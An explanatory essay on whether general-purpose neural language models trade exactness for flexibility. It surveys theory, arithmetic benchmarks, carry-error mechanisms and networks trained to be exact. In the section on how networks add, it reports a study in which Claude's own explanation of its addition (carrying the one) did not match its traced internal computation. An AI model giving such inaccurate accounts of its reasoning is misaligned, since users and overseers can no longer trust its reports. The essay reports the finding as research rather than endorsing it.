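# Do general-purpose neural models trade away exactness for flexibility?

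## What exactness means, and what is claimed to be lost

A pocket calculator gets every sum that fits on its display right, but it can do very little besides add, subtract, multiply and divide. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a contract or explain a tax form to a ten-year-old. It will also attempt any sum a user types in, but it sometimes gets the answer wrong. A popular explanation is that a system that can attempt anything has to give up doing any one thing perfectly. This explanation combines several claims, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

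Exactness here means giving the one correct output, to the last digit or character, every time and at any length. A system that gets 999 out of 1,000 sums right is accurate but not exact. The term applies only where a single correct output exists, as with a sum or a verbatim quotation, but not a sonnet. The length requirement is hard to meet. A pocket calculator can handle only eight or ten digits, though a few lines of code on an ordinary computer can add numbers as long as its memory can hold.

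Flexibility means handling many kinds of task, including loosely stated ones, without being programmed for each. The ability to handle loosely stated tasks matters as much as variety, because conventional machines lack it. Alan Turing made this point on 20 February 1947, in a lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), then only a design. He said users would have to tell such a machine exactly what they meant, or "trouble is bound to result".

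### Where a digit comes from

The same lecture gives an example of the kind of rule a conventional program follows. The ACE was to add binary numbers, strings of ones and zeros, one column at a time. In each column, a circuit counts the ones among three inputs: the two digits and the carry from the previous column. If there are no ones, it writes 0 and carries 0. If there is one, it writes 1 and carries 0. If there are two, it writes 0 and carries 1, and if there are three, it writes 1 and carries 1. These are the only possible cases, so an engineer who checks all four knows that the method is correct for numbers of any length, including the 32-digit numbers the ACE was to use.

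The remaining sources of error are human mistakes and broken parts. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) similarly observes that rule-based AI is free of errors if its programmers made none. Turing also distrusted the parts, so he wanted programs to keep testing identities that ought to hold and to stop the machine whenever a test failed.

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers in it that are set by training are called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next token of text, which can be a word, part of a word or a group of up to three digits. Then they usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody writes in a rule for addition, so whatever the model has learned about addition is somewhere in the weights.

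Suppose a user asks for 4,817 + 2,696, which is 7,513. The network takes in the context, which is all the text so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, often at random, weighted by those probabilities, and appends it to the context. The process then repeats for the next token. Say the model has already produced the 7 and the comma, and the network now gives "513" a probability of 98 percent and "413", the result of a dropped carry, 1 percent. With random selection, about one run in a hundred will then end in 7,413. The software could remove the randomness by always taking the top-ranked token, but if "413" ranks first, the model will give the same wrong answer every time.

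So nothing in the procedure guarantees a digit. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model that gives every string some positive probability, as language models commonly do, must sometimes hallucinate, or state something false as if it were fact. This result is weak on its own, because the probability could be one in a billion billion and no user would notice.

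The lack of a guarantee also doesn't settle whether a network can learn the rule. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a philosophy teacher's blog post, responds to the common argument that language models run on statistics while arithmetic runs on rules. It points out that people used to argue the same way about grammar, claiming that neural networks would never acquire a language because competence in one consists in following rules. Language models now write grammatical prose, so either grammar isn't a matter of rules or networks can learn them. A language model does follow a rule in any case, an enormous one made of matrix multiplications. It is unclear when that rule reduces to the small rule for adding when the inputs are sums.

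### Turing and von Neumann

The suspicion that exactness and intelligence conflict is about as old as the computer. Towards the end of his 1947 lecture, Turing discussed the objection that an intelligent machine is a contradiction in terms. The more aggressive form of the objection starts from the theorem that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built for that job must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician, according to the objection, would look for new methods of proof and eventually find the answer.

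Turing asked for "fair play" for machines, by which he meant letting them give an occasional wrong answer where they would otherwise give none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people give them another chance. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he concluded. He thought several theorems showed almost exactly this, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no pretence at infallibility.

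The theorems concern only problems that no fixed procedure can settle in every case. Addition isn't one of them, and Turing had explained earlier in the lecture how a simple circuit can do it. His argument is compatible with a machine that adds perfectly but sometimes guesses wrongly at proofs. He seems to have gone on assuming that machines would be good at arithmetic. Turing (1950) described the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human being, and remarked that a man posing as the machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

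The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to describing a real trade-off in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), where he compared how computers and nerves represent numbers. In a computer, losing one pulse can turn a number into nonsense. A nerve conveys the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires, typically 50 to 200 times a second, so losing a pulse or two hardly changes the frequency. But this method is less precise. Von Neumann estimated its precision at two or three decimal places, and thought a computer would need ten or twelve for work of similar complexity. He described this as trading "a deterioration in arithmetics" for "an improvement in logics", by which he meant reliability.

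He also explained how a brain could live with such poor arithmetic. In a long calculation errors pile up, and later steps amplify the early ones, so the damage depends on how many operations come one after another. Nervous systems seem to keep that number low: the retina, on his account, reorganizes the visual image in three successive steps. This is an exchange between two ways of representing numbers, though, and von Neumann didn't claim that a system has to be imprecise in order to do many things. (In separate work he showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.)

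### Three claims

The idea that general-purpose networks pay for their flexibility in exactness could mean any of these:

1. Breadth makes exactness impossible in principle.
2. Ordinary broad training fails to produce exactness, though the network could hold it.
3. A general network can be exact, but at a much higher cost than a program.

A single general-purpose network that added perfectly would disprove the claim of impossibility but not the claim about cost. Evidence for the claim about training would be a network that can represent an exact procedure but doesn't learn it from ordinary data.

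The case for impossibility rests mostly on theorems, and so far none of them rules out a neural model that is as exact as a calculator. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in a certain formal setting, any language model will err on infinitely many inputs, whatever its training. But "language model" here can mean any program that takes in and puts out sentences, so the result is not specific to neural networks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) compares this limit to that of computers, which have been very useful even though there are uncountably many functions they cannot compute.

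A second line of work is less relevant than it first appears, because it studies "breadth" in the sense of covering all the valid outputs of one language, not handling many kinds of task. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a generator that sees a stream of valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones. Their method eventually stops making errors, but it does so by shrinking the range of what it produces. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that this tradeoff is unavoidable for broad classes of languages, since a generator that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones. Later work, such as *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), studies how much breadth must be lost, using density as the measure. The generator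 in these studies also has to work from examples without knowing which language they come from, while the designer of an adder knows the rule from the start.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, using the example of a system that answers questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is so narrow that the example is compatible with the supposed trade between exactness and flexibility. It doesn't show whether a broad system can be exact.

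The claim about training is better supported. György and colleagues distinguish statistical learning from exact learning. In statistical learning, the goal is to find weights θ that keep the average loss, E[ℓ(Z, θ)], small, where Z is an example drawn from some distribution and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Exact learning replaces the average loss with the worst-case loss over all inputs. A single wrong answer among billions of possible inputs barely changes the average but raises the worst-case loss to 1.

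In their best illustration, a learner sees random pairs of 32-digit binary numbers, each labeled by one of two rules: "left is greater than right" or "left is greater than or equal to right". The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens once in about 4.3 billion random pairs. Until a tie appears, the learner cannot determine which rule produced the labels. György and colleagues prove a general bound, which implies here that with fewer than about 2.1 billion examples, any learner will fail on at least one of the two rules with probability at least a quarter, even though it could look flawless on random test pairs.

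Better examples help a great deal. For one simple type of learner, György and colleagues show that 130 well-chosen pairs would be enough. But the smallest such set is larger for more powerful learners, and finding it may not be feasible. In their analysis, a general learner also has more alternatives to rule out before it reaches the exact rule, because it starts with few preferences. A language model in training, for example, has no initial reason to treat the token "7" differently from the token "the". At the other extreme, a learner that returns "greater than or equal" whatever data it sees is exact immediately but, like the calculator, useful for nothing else.

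György and colleagues conclude that exact learning is possible and that researchers should aim for it directly. They also cite a result by Van den Broeck (2023) that closely fits the claim about training. If a transformer, the type of network behind language models, starts with weights that solve a certain logic problem exactly, training it on instances of that problem by next-token prediction can destroy the exact solution.

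Kalai and colleagues get to errors by a different route. They turn a language model into a classifier by counting a string as valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings, and δ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data at that threshold. Standard next-token training keeps δ small. So a model that can't tell valid strings from errors will produce errors, even if its training text had none. This bites hard on arbitrary facts, where there is no pattern to learn. For addition there is a perfectly good pattern. A model that had learned it would misclassify nothing, and the bound would then permit an error rate of zero.

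In a small test from May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, gets such counts right reliably because it first writes reasoning tokens, intermediate text in which it spells the word out and checks each letter. R1 is no narrower than V3, which counts against blaming breadth for the error. But R1's method takes far more computation than a program that compares eight characters. A model with 30 billion weights, all of them in use, does about 30 billion multiplications for every token it writes.

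### The arithmetic of long tasks

How much a small error rate matters depends on the length of the job. Let p be the per-step accuracy, the probability that a system gets one step right. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find out how long a task can be before success drops to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the horizon length in this form. The usual choice for s is one half, but a 50 percent chance of a clean run is a low standard for anything resembling a calculator, so the table also gives the figures for a 99 percent chance.

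| Per-step accuracy | Steps at even odds | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | about 10 |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 | about 100 |
| 0.9999993 | about 1 million | about 14,500 |

An even chance of completing a million steps without error therefore requires an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step. A 99 percent chance requires a rate of about 1 in 100 million.

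When p is close to 1, the horizon at even odds is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors tenfold makes the feasible task ten times longer. On a test of single steps, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation, which is the illusion in Sinha and colleagues' title. The formula also separates exactness from very high accuracy, because the horizon is finite for any p below 1 and unlimited only at p = 1, where the logarithm is zero.

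The formula holds only if each step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, and the system never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues credit both assumptions to an earlier argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They use the formula only as an illustration, because accuracy in their own measured runs gradually falls as the task goes on.

Either assumption can change the answer greatly. If p = 0.99 and errors are independent, the chance of completing a 1,000-step task without an error is about 1 in 23,000. If errors instead cluster, so that one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect, per-step accuracy is still 0.99, but the chance of an error-free run is 99 percent. Error correction can matter as much. A system that detects and repairs 99 of every 100 errors has an effective error rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, which raises the number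 of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of no uncorrected error from 69 to nearly 7,000.

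## Adding two long numbers

Long addition is the easiest place to test claims about exactness because every sum has one correct answer, the method is simple, and the numbers can be any length. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) gave seven AI systems the same 10,000 sums. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and asked, "What is A + B? Write just the answer."

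The systems were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The grading was lenient. It ignored commas and accepted a response with several numbers if one of them was correct.

All six models without code fell well short of 100 percent accuracy as the numbers grew. Most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Bigger models tended to do better, but a simple calculator beat all of them, most clearly beyond 50 digits. Models were sometimes more accurate on longer numbers than on shorter ones, which would be odd for a system that follows the schoolbook method and makes occasional mistakes.

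It is unclear how much reasoning the models did before giving these answers. The paper does not state a reasoning setting, and some of these models can write reasoning tokens before the visible answer even when a user asks for the answer alone. Bie and colleagues tried other prompts and found none that gave significantly better accuracy, but rewording a prompt is different from allowing more reasoning.

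### Shifted columns and close carries

Most of the models' mistakes look like a failure at one of two points in the schoolbook method.

One kind of error is misalignment, where the digits of one number shift sideways relative to the other. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the second number shifts one place to the right, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456, or 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would meet that criterion about once in 50,000 tries.

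The other is a close carry error, in which a column adds up to 9, including anything carried into it, and the model carries anyway, or the column adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. For 10 + 19, which is 29, any answer in the thirties counts as this error. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10. Other carrying mistakes were much rarer, so the risk of a mistake depends on how close a column's total is to the threshold for carrying. An adding circuit doesn't have this weakness, because it can distinguish 9 from 10 as easily as 3 from 4.

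| Model | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Across all the models, nearly 18,000 answers, more than a quarter of the total, fit one of these two patterns. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

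The tokens help explain the misalignments. GPT-5 reads a number in groups of three digits from the left, and any one or two digits left over form the last token. It made fewer mistakes at lengths divisible by three, where every group is full. In the earlier example, 4817 + 2696, the leading groups are 481 and 269, which add up to 750, and the leftovers are 7 and 6. The leftovers carry at ten, whereas a full group carries at a thousand, so the network has to keep track of how many digits the last group has, or it will misalign the columns.

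This explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is a correlation. Misalignments in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rise and fall in a cycle of three, and their most common shift is exactly three places. The Gemini and Gemma models read one digit at a time, show no such cycle, and usually slip by one place. But these single-digit models also tended to misalign more often overall, so grouping may help on balance and do harm only when the groups are uneven. In earlier work that Bie and colleagues cite, Singh and Strouse made GPT-4 more accurate by adding separators that force the grouping to start from the right, as commas do in print. Since the placement of separators affects these errors, they are probably not caused by the range of tasks a model can handle.

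Errors on close carries fit the formula for long tasks quite well. If a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability q, independently of the others, its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is (1 − q)ⁿ. To test this formula, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries a model got right before its first carrying error. The counts often followed the formula closely, most of all for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than it predicts.

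This kind of error depends on the close carries rather than on every digit. A 100-digit sum has about 20 close carries. A model that misses one in a hundred of them would complete about 82 percent of such sums without a carrying error. To reach 99 percent, it could miss only one in 2,000.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better, because it usually wrote a short Python script to calculate the sum. It still made some mistakes. Sometimes it didn't use the tool, and sometimes the script calculated the right answer but the model copied it out wrongly, since repeating a 100-digit number also requires getting every digit right.

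### More reasoning and newer models

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have probably surpassed at least some of their results. The closest later test is in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 number tasks. Those tasks include comparing decimals, converting fractions and counting digits as well as addition, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Google's.

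The share of exactly correct answers still fell sharply with length, from 76.6 percent on the shorter inputs to 40.2 percent on the longer ones for GPT-5.4, and from 82.2 to 50.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Ni ran Gemini 3 at two reasoning settings, and the size of its drop depended heavily on the setting. It fell from 92.5 to 63.4 percent with minimal reasoning, but only from 86.4 to 85.0 percent with a high setting.

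Extra reasoning almost eliminated Gemini 3's drop in accuracy on longer inputs, but it used about 6,000 reasoning tokens per question and 21 times as many tokens in total. It also made the model slightly less accurate on shorter inputs. Ni attributes the improvement to the model using reasoning tokens to write down carries and line up columns. This is consistent with DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters by spelling out the word. Even so, a system that gets 15 percent of its answers wrong is far less reliable than a calculator.

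*LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, suggests further progress. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got 35 out of 35 multiplications right, including nine digits by nine. This doesn't establish exactness, since a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get all 35 right about a third of the time. Nobody seems to have repeated the 100-digit addition test on models from late 2026, so we can't assume either that they still make mistakes at 20 digits or that they are exact at 100.

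### How a network adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study that traced Claude's internal computation, found two pathways at work when Claude adds 36 and 59. One adds rough values, such as 40 and 60, to get roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit. It includes a feature, a recognizable pattern of activity, that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes adding the ones and carrying the one, which doesn't match the trace.

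In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a related structure in three mid-sized models, which represent each number as a point on a kind of helix. The point's height grows with the number, while its angle repeats. With a period of ten, for example, the angle gives the last digit. They argue that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The method can be unreliable. GPT-J got only 80.5 percent of two-digit sums right, according to IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI.

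Combining a rough total with an exact last digit works for small sums because any estimate within five of the true answer picks out the right number. Long sums leave less room for error, partly because of the order in which a model writes the digits. A pupil starts from the right and knows each carry by the time it is needed, but a language model that answers directly starts from the left, so it must work out whether columns it hasn't written yet will produce a carry.

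Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models estimate the carry by looking just one column ahead. For 147 + 291, the hundreds digits add up to 3, and the tens digits (4 + 9 = 13) carry 1, making it 4. Looking one column ahead fails if the tens digits add up to exactly 9, because the carry then depends on the units. With three numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 2, so the carry out of a column is uncertain when its digits total 8, 9, 18 or 19. This is one reason why adding three numbers is harder for models than adding two.

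### The carry as an estimate

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, have a more quantitative account. They define the carry potential of a column as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number.

In 499 + 500, the tens and the units each add up to 9, so the potential for the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. There is no carry, and the answer is 999. In 499 + 501, the units add up to 10, so the potential is 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00, the carry is 1, and the answer is 1,000. By contrast, in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, about halfway between 1 and 2, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 6.

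A program would work out the carry exactly in all three cases. Wen and colleagues propose that a language model instead holds an estimate of the potential, Φ + ε, and rounds that down. They call this the noisy quantization model. The error ε follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

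where Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. The two terms cover an estimate that drops below the whole number underneath it and one that reaches the whole number above. The next table applies the formula with σ = 0.05. Wen and colleagues measured that value on sums of three ten-digit numbers, so for the three-digit examples the percentages are only illustrations.

| Carry potential | True carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
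|---|---|---|
| 1.51 (123 + 392 + 136) | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.90 | 0 | about 2% |
| 0.95 | 0 | about 16% |
| 0.99 (499 + 500) | 0 | about 42% |
| 1.00 (499 + 501) | 1 | 50% |

The main evidence comes from a test of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums. Wen and colleagues made it write the answer straight after the equals sign, with no intermediate working. Errors were most common where the potential was near a whole number and nearly absent halfway between whole numbers. The fitted curve accounted for 80 percent of the variation in error rates, and at the digit position they studied most closely, 93 percent of wrong digits were off by one. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT, showed the same pattern with a somewhat looser fit.

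In one example, Qwen3-4B had to add 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401. The millions digit of the answer should be 8, but the model wrote 9. The parts of the numbers to the right of the millions column add up to 899,060, so the potential, which is that sum divided by a million, is 0.899. The model behaved as if the potential had reached 1, which would have carried a 1 into the millions column.

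"Noise" here means variation in the estimate's error from one sum to another. The error doesn't vary between runs of the same sum, because the model always took its top-ranked token. The noise grows quickly as more numbers are added, with σ at about 0.05 for three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a potential exactly halfway between two whole numbers has about a 5 percent chance of producing a wrong carry.

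An estimate of this kind can't be exact at every length. Von Neumann credited nerves with two or three decimal places of precision, and Qwen3-4B's carry estimate has little more than one. More precision would help, but no fixed amount is enough, because each extra column of nines brings the carry and no-carry cases ten times closer together. For 499,999 + 500,000 the potential is 0.99999, and for 499,999 + 500,001 it is 1.00000. To get every such sum right, a network has to pass the carry along as a definite 0 or 1, as the ACE's circuit did.

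Random tests rarely reveal this weakness. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write an adding mechanism directly into the weights of small Qwen models. The modified models answered every random test sum of up to 30 digits correctly, but they can fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9. A run of at least five such columns occurs in only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums. To find out whether a model is exact, a tester has to construct such cases, just as György and colleagues' learner needed to see a tie.

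### Reading the correct digit from a wrong answer

Sometimes a network holds the information it needs and still writes the wrong digit. Researchers look for that information with probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. At the fifth digit of the answer, Wen and colleagues' probes of Qwen3-4B's final layer read the last digit of the column total with 98.6 percent accuracy, the true carry with 96.8 percent and the correct answer digit with 94.9 percent.

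Those figures mix cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. A better measure is the share of wrong digits that are fixed when a probe for the correct digit overrules the model, which was 32 percent in Qwen3-4B and 42 percent in Qwen3-8B. So the correct digit can often be read from a model that outputs the wrong one, but in most failures the probe missed it too. The probes also had hidden layers and could do a little arithmetic themselves. Their success shows that the model contained the information needed for the right answer, but not that it had already computed that answer.

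Wen and colleagues also tried a correction method that checks each answer digit against two probes, one for the last digit of the column total and one for the carry potential. If the column total ends in 4 and the potential is 1.5, the answer digit should be 5, and the method replaces any other digit. If the potential is instead 1.95, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a carry of 1 or 2, so the method accepts either 5 or 6.

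With that tolerance, the method corrected 30 percent of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and left 98 percent of its right ones unchanged. The share of fully correct sums rose from 28.1 to 32.4 percent. With no tolerance, it corrected 44 percent of the wrong digits but made about 6 percent of the right ones wrong. The share of fully correct sums fell to 23.2 percent, because each sum has ten or more digits and a single wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong.

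The method gets two out of three sums wrong, so it is mainly useful as evidence of where the errors come from. When Wen and colleagues gave it the true carry instead of its estimate, digit accuracy rose from 86.7 to 96.0 percent. Giving it the true column total instead raised accuracy only to 90.5 percent, so the estimated carry is the larger source of error. They also pushed the network's activity along the direction that separates one carry from the next. In the cases they report, digits near a boundary changed with a smaller push than digits far from one. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the network's output depends on this direction.

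Breadth doesn't seem to be the cause of the noisy carry. Wen and colleagues examined small transformers that another group had trained only on addition. Partway through training, these networks made the same kind of errors near whole-number potentials. After full training, the digits formed more separate clusters inside the network, which suggests that much of the ambiguity had gone. Bie and colleagues also point out that theorists generally place addition among the tasks a transformer can solve exactly. This evidence favors the claim about training over the claim of impossibility. A network can apparently represent the rule, but ordinary training seems to stop at an estimate that is good enough for most sums.

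## Multiplication, and networks made to be exact

Multiplying two long numbers requires a product for every pair of digits as well as the carrying that addition needs. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small language models 16,991 products to complete, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The prompt was only the two numbers and an equals sign. The models had no room to write out intermediate steps and always output their top-ranked token.

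The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8 percent of the problems exactly right, and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, got 25.0 percent. Nearly half of the problems multiplied two two-digit numbers, and accuracy fell quickly with longer numbers. Qwen3.5-2B scored 56.4 percent overall but only 26.5 percent when both numbers had three digits. Its wrong answers were usually close, with an average error of 1.1 percent. For example, 47 × 86 is 4,042, so a model that answers 4,062 is off by half a percent.

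That made-up answer also has the most common flaw in Qwen3.5-2B's products, a wrong tens digit with the same parity (odd or even) as the right one. Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity, so chance would produce a match 44 percent of the time, but Qwen3.5-2B produced one 92.7 percent of the time. The effect was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one, as in addition, but the noisy quantization model did not fit. On two-digit products, it predicted the error rates worse than a flat average would. One likely reason is that carries are much larger in multiplication. The carry potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99 but stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers.

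These scores alone can't show whether breadth causes the errors. One of the five models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had extra training in mathematics, yet it scored 50.4 percent, lower than both general Qwen3.5 models. But it belongs to an older generation, so this is weak evidence that specializing doesn't help.

Multiplication should be harder than addition for networks that add by combining angles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found language models do. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplication has no such shortcut when angles are the only encoding. A network has to recover the digits from the angles, multiply and sum them, carry, and convert the result back into angles. Encoding the logarithm of each number makes multiplication easy, because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y, but then addition loses its shortcut.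 Kreitner and colleagues tried and failed to build a model that held both encodings and switched between them. The trade-off between the two tasks is real, but it comes from the number format rather than from a limit on what a network can hold.

### What ordinary training misses

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch only on products of two four-digit numbers. The networks wrote each answer from the units digit upwards, so they didn't have to guess at carries. After ordinary training on 80,800 question-and-answer pairs, the network got about 81 percent of digits right but only about 1 percent of whole products. More training didn't help, and neither did using twelve layers instead of two, though Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion weights that reached 95 percent.

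Breadth can't explain this failure, because the network had no other task.

If the errors had been independent, 81 percent accuracy per digit would have made about 19 percent of the eight-digit answers fully correct. The actual figure was far lower because nearly every answer had a mistake somewhere in the middle. To see what is special about the middle, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Digit k of the product then comes from three steps:

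1. Add up aᵢ × bⱼ for every pair with i + j = k.
2. Add the carry from the previous column. Call the result the running sum, ĉₖ.
3. Write the last digit of ĉₖ and carry the rest.

For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

In a four-digit by four-digit product, the units digit depends on one pair of input digits, while the thousands digit depends on four pairs directly and six more through the carry. With ordinary training, the model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the leading digit, and eventually the hundreds digit, but never the four between the hundreds digit and the leading digit. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a setting of the weights that small adjustments cannot improve even though a much better setting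 exists.

They got a two-layer network out of this trap in two ways. In the first, they started with examples that include the working, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408, and deleted eight more tokens of working at each pass through the data until only the question and answer were left. The network then answered all 1,000 test products correctly without writing any working. In the second, they kept the ordinary examples but also penalized the network during training whenever a simple readout of its internal activity failed to predict the running sum ĉₖ. That network reached 99 percent accuracy.

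Bai and colleagues then examined how the network multiplies after training on disappearing steps. A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In this network, heads in the first layer each combine one digit from each factor and leave the result at an intermediate position. To produce an answer digit, heads in the second layer collect the pairs that digit depends on. For the hundreds digit these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ for the carry. The running sum is much easier to read from this network than from the one that failed.

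The successful network also arranges the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A network that represented the correct pentagon but not the correct corner would make errors like Qwen3.5-2B's. Bolton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they haven't yet looked inside the models to test it.

These experiments are the best evidence so far for the claim about training. The same small network can implement a working method for multiplication, but it doesn't learn one from plain examples. It is less certain that the method is exact, because the test covered only 1,000 of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. The network also learned to multiply numbers of only one length.

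### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a line, where two digits that must be combined can be far apart. Wei instead places two binary numbers along two sides of a grid, where each cell starts with the product of its two bits. Long multiplication then needs only interactions between neighboring cells. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one cell diagonally towards it. In the first column, a cell that holds 2 or 3 keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes a carry of 1 to the next cell.

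Take 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, where all four bit products are 1. The first column, lowest bit first, goes through these states:

- Start: 1, 1, 0, 0
- Step 1: 1, 2, 1, 0
- Step 2: 1, 0, 2, 0
- Step 3: 1, 0, 0, 1

The last line is 1001 in binary, or 9.

Wei trained a network with 321 weights to carry out one such step. It is a neural cellular automaton, which repeatedly applies the same small network to every cell and its eight neighbors. Training took 15 seconds and used numbers of two to six bits. The network then got every test product right at every length Wei tried, up to 4,096 bits, or 2,467 decimal digits. Wei tested 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths.

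Checking every case would be stronger evidence of the network's exactness than those samples. Under the correct rule no cell ever holds more than 3, so a cell and its neighbors can be in only a few thousand different states. An engineer who checked them all, as with the four cases in the ACE's adding circuit, would know that the network is right at any length that fits in memory. A trained neural network can therefore be fully exact.

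We can infer much less about general models from this result, because Wei supplied much of the solution in advance. The grid starts with the bit products filled in. Each cell has an extra input, cos(πv), that shows whether its value v is odd or even. Training supplies the correct next state for every step, so the network never has to discover the method. After each step, the software rounds every cell to a whole number, which stops small errors from building up. Language models don't round this way inside the network, although writing out a digit as a token has a similar effect.

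It also isn't a transformer. Wei gave the same grid to several other kinds of network, including three transformers, and they all learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on grids larger than those in training. Wei argues that the transformers failed because their attention always divides a fixed total among all the cells, so a pattern learned on a small grid turns into noise on a large one. Wei also cites work on fixed lengths by Qiu and colleagues, who raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit products from 0 to 99.9 percent by changing the digit order, the depth and the mix of training examples. That result also favors the claim about training.

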